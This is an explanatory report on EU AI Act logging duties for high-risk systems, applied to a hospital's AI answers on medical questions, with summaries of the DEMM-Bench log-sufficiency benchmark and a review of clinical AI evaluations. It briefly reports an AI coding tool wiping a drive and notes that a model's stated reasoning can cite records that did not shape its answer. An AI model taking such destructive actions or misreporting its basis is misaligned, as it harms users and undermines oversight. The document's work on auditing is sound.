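Someone reviewing an answer months later depends on what the software stored. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purposes of these logs include identifying risks and monitoring how the system performs after sale, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

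The record-keeping duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Duty | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
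| Mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format | Generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Keep logs and meet the other high-risk requirements | Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs and meet the other high-risk requirements | Medical devices and other products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

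High-risk systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A medical system sold in early 2028 and not significantly redesigned afterwards might therefore never have to keep these logs.

The transparency duties already in force do little to help someone review an answer, because a notice that an AI system wrote the text does not show which sources the system used. Article 13 would require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but the same postponement covers it.

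Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions must keep them with the documentation they already maintain under financial services law, so a supervisor who asks why a bank's system gave a customer a low credit score should find the log among the bank's other records. Like the rest of the high-risk rules, this one applies to credit scoring from December 2027.

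Six months is short for medicine, since a patient may complain years after treatment. A hospital should therefore set its own period, probably one that matches the rules for medical records.

Article 12 also does not specify most of what a log must contain. It gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must identify the database searched and the people who verified the result. A similar list for medical answers would help, because an evidence pack also comes from searching a particular collection at a particular time.

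*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but not how a person exercised oversight, such as whether anyone questioned the answer. Regulators may not share this interpretation of the law, but the practical point is sound. An inquiry would learn little about whether a doctor considered the FDA's advice from a log showing that she received the metformin answer at 09:14 and prescribed the drug at 09:15.

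Recording which citations doctors open would help, but it would also monitor them. If a hospital judged doctors by how many citations they opened, some doctors would open links without reading them, making the count as easy to game as a citation check. It would be safer to use the records to investigate particular cases and improve the software.

### What a stored record can establish

A reviewer needs more than the evidence pack to reconstruct an answer. The table lists what a hospital should store and which questions each item leaves unanswered.

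| Stored item | What a reviewer can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the patient details supplied, the user and the time | What the doctor asked and what the software knew about the patient | Whether the chart was accurate |
| Search queries, collection version, scores, weights, ties, and records left out at the cut-off | Why each record entered the pack | Whether a better search would have found other evidence |
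| The full text, version, hash and order of the records | What the model received | Whether the records were sound |
| The model's version, instructions and settings | Which system wrote the answer | Whether the answer relied on the pack |
| The answer as the doctor saw it, with the cited passages | What the doctor could read | Whether the passages support the claims, which takes judgement |
| Each check, the version of the checker, its verdict, and any rejected drafts | Which faults the software looked for and found | Whether the checker missed others |
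| Citations opened, corrections, and the final decision | What the doctor did | What she understood and how much the answer influenced her |

Whether the model relied on the evidence pack is the hardest question to settle afterwards. A reviewer would have to change record A and rerun the model many times, which is possible only while the same model is available. If the company that runs it has replaced it, the new model's behaviour would be weak evidence about the old one. A hospital that wants to know whether its system relies on the pack should therefore test this before putting the system into use, and keep the results.

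Reviewers can't rely on a model's explanation of its reasoning to establish the basis of an answer, because the explanation can cite a record that had no effect on that answer.

The record also needs protection from the people it might embarrass, because someone who can replace both a stored file and its hash can alter the record without leaving a mismatch. Depositing the hashes with an outside body when the record is made would prevent this, and would not require sending that body any patient data.

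### A log is not always enough evidence

A large log may not contain what an auditor needs. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of treating a record's existence as proof that it does. The benchmark concerns AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files. The paper opens with a case reported in December 2025, in which the coding tool Antigravity wiped a drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would still need to know who or what acted, with whose permission, and on what basis.

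DEMM-Bench has 64 invented cases, which combine eight kinds of records with eight ways of degrading them. For each case, a program has to decide whether the records are sufficient to answer questions about one decision. The questions cover eight properties:

- who acted
- what authority they had
- what they did
- which policy applied
- the basis for the decision
- which resources the action affected
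- the stage in the system's life at which it happened
- how strongly someone can verify the record

Solozobov compared simple rules with a program that checks each property separately. A rule that accepted any case with a trace (a step-by-step log of what the system did) wrongly classified the evidence as sufficient in 75% of cases, as did a rule that checked only for records in the right format. A rule that checked for a ledger made this error in 50% of cases, and the program made it in none.

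These percentages do not show how often real logs are inadequate. Solozobov created the cases and set the correct answers with fixed rules, without human reviewers. A rule that accepts every log gets every case built to be insufficient wrong, so its error rate depends largely on how many such cases the benchmark contains.

The program that examined each property never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. A program that always declared the evidence insufficient would never overclaim either, but it would be useless to an auditor. The approach is Solozobov's own, so an independent test would be more convincing.

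The distinction is still useful for a hospital. Suppose its log has this entry for the doctor's question: "09:14, user 212, answer delivered, two citations, all checks passed." The entry shows who asked, when, and that the software replied, but not which version of record A the model received, what "all checks" covered, or whether the hospital had approved the system for questions about prescribing. Even if such an entry were correctly formatted and kept unaltered for six months, an inquiry could still be unable to reconstruct the advice.

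The best way to find such gaps is to rehearse a review. The hospital picks an old answer at random and gives the stored record to someone who did not help build the system. That person tries to establish what the doctor asked, what evidence the model received, and why the software selected it. If they cannot answer one of these questions, the log is missing something it should include.

### How little testing has taken place in live use

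Regulators and hospitals also need evidence about how systems perform with real staff and patients. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) reviewed 157 studies of language-model systems used in health care that retrieve evidence before answering. The studies appeared between January 2024 and 14 May 2026, and more than half covered systems that answer clinical questions.

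| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation by people | 94 of 157 | 59.9% |
| A separate test of the search | 47 of 157 | 29.9% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 | 28.7% |
| Whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 of 157 | 26.1% |
| Detailed checking of claims against evidence | 22 of 157 | 14.0% |
| Testing in a clinical workflow, in a prospective study or in deployment | 17 of 157 | 10.8% |

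The other 140 studies tested their systems only offline, for example on stored questions. The 17 exceptions were not all trials with patients, because the category also includes tests within a clinical workflow. Wu found that few of them examined detailed support for claims, the handling of contradictory evidence, or safety. A doctor is most likely to need help with these matters, since she seldom has time to check them all.

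Many of the human evaluations are also hard to interpret. Only 26 of the 94 reported how well their reviewers agreed. Feng and colleagues did, which is how we know that their doctors agreed little about verifiability. Of all 157 studies, 41 used an LLM judge, and only 15 of those described any measures to control its bias.

Researchers may have run tests they didn't report, and companies may have unpublished results from systems in use. But the review probably gives a favourable picture of the published research, because Wu searched for papers using terms such as "evaluation", "safety" and "hallucination", which would tend to find work by the researchers who took testing most seriously.
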